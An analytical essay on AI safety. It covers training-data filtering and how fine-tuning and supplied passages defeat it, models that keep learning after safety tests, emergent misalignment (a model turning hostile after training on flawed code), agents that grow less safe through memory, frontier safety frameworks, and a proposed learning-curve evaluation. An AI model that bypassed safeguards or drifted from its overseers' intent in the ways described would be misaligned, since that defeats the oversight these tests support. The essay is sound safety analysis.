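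The filter gave no such protection against learning in the context window. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The researchers point out that a person with a search engine could have read the same passage, so the model might add little. This argument is good for a single fact in one passage, but weaker for a model that can combine hundreds of papers its user wouldn't understand.

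Better sample efficiency would weaken the filter. Filtering protects a model only while an attacker has less text than the model needs to learn the subject. If a filtered model needed a billion tokens, one that learned ten times as efficiently would need 100 million, about a third of the 305 million the researchers used. Some of the necessary methods already exist. If Kim and colleagues' 17.5-fold saving on mathematical text applied here, 305 million tokens would teach a model as much as about 5 billion do now. A model that learned as efficiently as a student could learn the subject from a shelf of textbooks.

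Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. A likely reason is that hacking draws on ordinary programming, which Moonshot did not want to remove, whereas the biology questions depended on facts that a model can't easily work out. But Kimi is also far larger than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and larger models may be better at reconstructing what their training left out. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to filter both subjects from the training data of models of several sizes.

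### Systems that keep learning after their tests

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. Developers' current argument that this won't happen rests partly on their models being too weak to do it. Anthropic says that when such a risk first becomes plausible, the case for a model's safety may "rely heavily on capability limitations", such as evidence that it couldn't sabotage work without anyone noticing. That evidence goes out of date if the model keeps learning after it is deployed.

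Suppose a model scores 50 on a test of such abilities, a score of 70 would be dangerous, and the model gains 5 points each time its experience in use doubles. It would reach 70 after four doublings, or 16 times as much experience. If it scored 50 after one week of use, it would become dangerous after 16 weeks. Pooling experience across many copies could shorten this to less than a day.

A model's aims can change too. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, though nobody had trained it to do so. A model that learned every night from its customers' work could change in similar ways between safety tests.

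Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a much more extreme version. He points out that a person controlling an unfamiliar robot improves rapidly within a few hours, without a redesigned brain. He thinks future AI will use a single design that can work out any job in the same way. Testing what such a system can do on its first day would then give almost no information about what it could do a month later. He also thinks getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, which would leave little time to develop better tests.

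The main reply is that today's models have fixed weights and usually lose a harmful lesson when a session ends, so each new session starts from the model the developer tested. This is a strong argument for treating present capability as a reasonable guide to current products.

But agents can already carry some lessons forward without changing their weights. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao et al., 2025) found that agents became less safe as they accumulated memories of earlier work. Test length also matters. In *EdgeBench*, an evaluator who stopped after two hours would have missed almost a quarter of what Claude Opus 4.8 achieved in twelve. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If a system learned in use, developers would have to worry about such changes within one model as well as between models.

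Developers can limit this risk now by testing agents with the files and notes they will have after weeks of work, and by deleting those records if the tests go badly. Developers would lose that option once agents learned by updating their weights.

### Who could build a dangerous system

As long as progress depends on huge amounts of data, only rich companies can lead, because they have to pay for the experts, training environments and computation. But other companies can follow cheaply through distillation, which means asking a leading model millions of questions and training their own models on the answers. Dwarkesh thinks this explains an Epoch AI finding that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He argues that followers would be further behind if training methods were driving progress, because outsiders can't copy those methods through a public service the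 way they can copy data.

Published research and staff who change employers also spread training methods, so the short delay is weaker evidence than he suggests. Forecasters can still use the delay, whatever its cause. If open models also trail by four months in hacking, they will match Astra's September abilities in about January 2027. O'Brien and colleagues cite older estimates of six to twelve months, which would move that date to between March and September 2027.

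A company that kept a much more efficient learning method secret might hold a longer lead than today's companies do, because its rivals couldn't extract the method from the model's answers. If researchers published the method instead, a great many people could use it.

Byrnes expects the second outcome. He guesses that one consumer gaming graphics card will be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. Tens of thousands of groups around the world would then have the necessary hardware. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that in this case it would be only marginally helpful for governments to know where every large data centre was and what code it was running. Byrnes also does not think governments could realistically regulate the small experiments that he expects to produce the method.

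His estimate depends on how much the brain stores and computes. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or one bit per thousand synapses. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good gaming graphics card. If each synapse instead counted as one half-byte parameter, the total would be 50,000 gigabytes.

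Byrnes also expects training to take a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. The largest of those took roughly $10^{24}$ to $10^{25}$ operations, so his method would need $10^{21}$ to $10^{22}$. A card that performs $10^{14}$ operations a second would finish in four months to three years. The same card would take about 300 years to perform the $10^{24}$ operations that Erdil derives from the brain's speed. Byrnes can therefore be right only if human-level learning takes 100 to 1,000 times less computation than Erdil estimates.

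People who expect known methods to close the sample-efficiency gap, mostly by using more computation, conclude that controls on computing hardware will keep working. They are less sure that the controls will stop people from running a trained model, which might need only one card. They think someone with a stolen copy could use it but couldn't improve it much on the same hardware.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* makes a different objection, which holds even if Byrnes is right about where the technology ends up. New methods usually work first in an inefficient form that needs a lot of hardware, so the commenter expects someone with a large cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Governments that monitored data centres would have a chance to notice.

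That warning would come only if a group with a large cluster adopted the method early. Otherwise, the best place to look for evidence would be small published experiments. If a learner needed only a tenth as many examples in several unrelated fields, without extra computation, that would support Byrnes's view long before any large model used the method.

### What the safety frameworks test

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that ties precautions to thresholds, most of them based on what a model can do or help someone do.

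| | Chemical and biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training, or replaces a scarce specialist | Replaces all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or probably helps to double the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Helps novices create known threats (High), or helps an expert create a new one (Critical) | Equals a mid-career engineer for every researcher (High), or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time (Critical) |

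OpenAI also has thresholds for cyberattacks, while Anthropic's current list has no separate one. Only the conditions about the pace of research in the table measure a rate, and that rate is how fast a company improves its models rather than how fast a model learns. These conditions also respond late. OpenAI requires the faster pace to last several months and calls this a lagging indicator. A new learning method like the one Byrnes expects could appear and become dangerous before either company measured a change.

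The companies do consider more than a model's score on the day of a test. When OpenAI explained its choice of risk categories in an early version of its framework, it noted that fine-tuning might bring out more of a model's abilities. In the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, Google DeepMind warned that revisions over the next few months could reach its threshold for helping novices. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

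Anthropic once had similar rules. Until October 2024, its policy specified how much computation to spend on drawing out a model's abilities and required a sixfold safety margin. The 2024 revision replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates of how further research would affect the results, because Anthropic thought the science was too immature to determine the right size. The revision also called for new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven months. Version 3.4, still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026), requires a risk report every three to six months, plus an extra analysis when a publicly released model is significantly more capable than those already analysed.

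These rules cover improvements the developer makes, not how many examples a user or thief would need to teach the released model a dangerous skill. OpenAI came closest to measuring this before it released open-weight models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues trained one of those models to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then tested it. It remained weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already released. Their result shows what a capable attacker could achieve with one large effort, but not how quickly the model improved during training.

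OpenAI has a chance to add such a measurement. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its framework after Astra neared the critical threshold. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, so the company is already willing to accept substantial overhead for safety measures.

### A test that reports a learning curve

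A developer could choose several harmless skills, such as repairing faults in an invented type of equipment, that resemble a dangerous one, and keep all the material private. Evaluators would then give separate copies of the model 0, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples. Some copies would get as many examples as fit in the context window, some would keep notes over several weeks, and others would train on the examples. Evaluators should use copies that don't refuse requests, since an attacker would remove refusals first. For each number of examples, they would score the model on new cases and average the results over several sets of examples.

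If the average score rises from $s_1$ after one example by $b$ points per doubling, it reaches a dangerous level $s^*$ after

$$n^* = 2^{(s^* - s_1)/b}$$

examples. The developer would compare $n^*$ with the number of examples an attacker could realistically get. A model that starts at 30 and gains 5 points per doubling reaches 70 after 256 examples. That is no obstacle to someone attacking software, but at one laboratory experiment a week it would take about five years. The developer should also report how uncertain the slope is. If the true gain were 4 points per doubling, the model would need 1,024 examples, four times as many.

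The computation would cost little compared with training the model. Each curve in *Deep Ignorance* took about 34 processor-hours for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. A model with 5 trillion parameters would need roughly 700 times as many, which would cost about $75,000 at $3 an hour. Good test material would be harder to produce, because evaluators need to test skills that are new to the model but similar enough to the dangerous skill for the results to apply to it.

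An attacker might also train the model better than the evaluators did, so the true $n^*$ could be lower than the measured one. The true $n^*$ will fall further as training methods improve, even for models released years earlier. A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so it should repeat the test whenever someone finds a much more efficient way to train the model.
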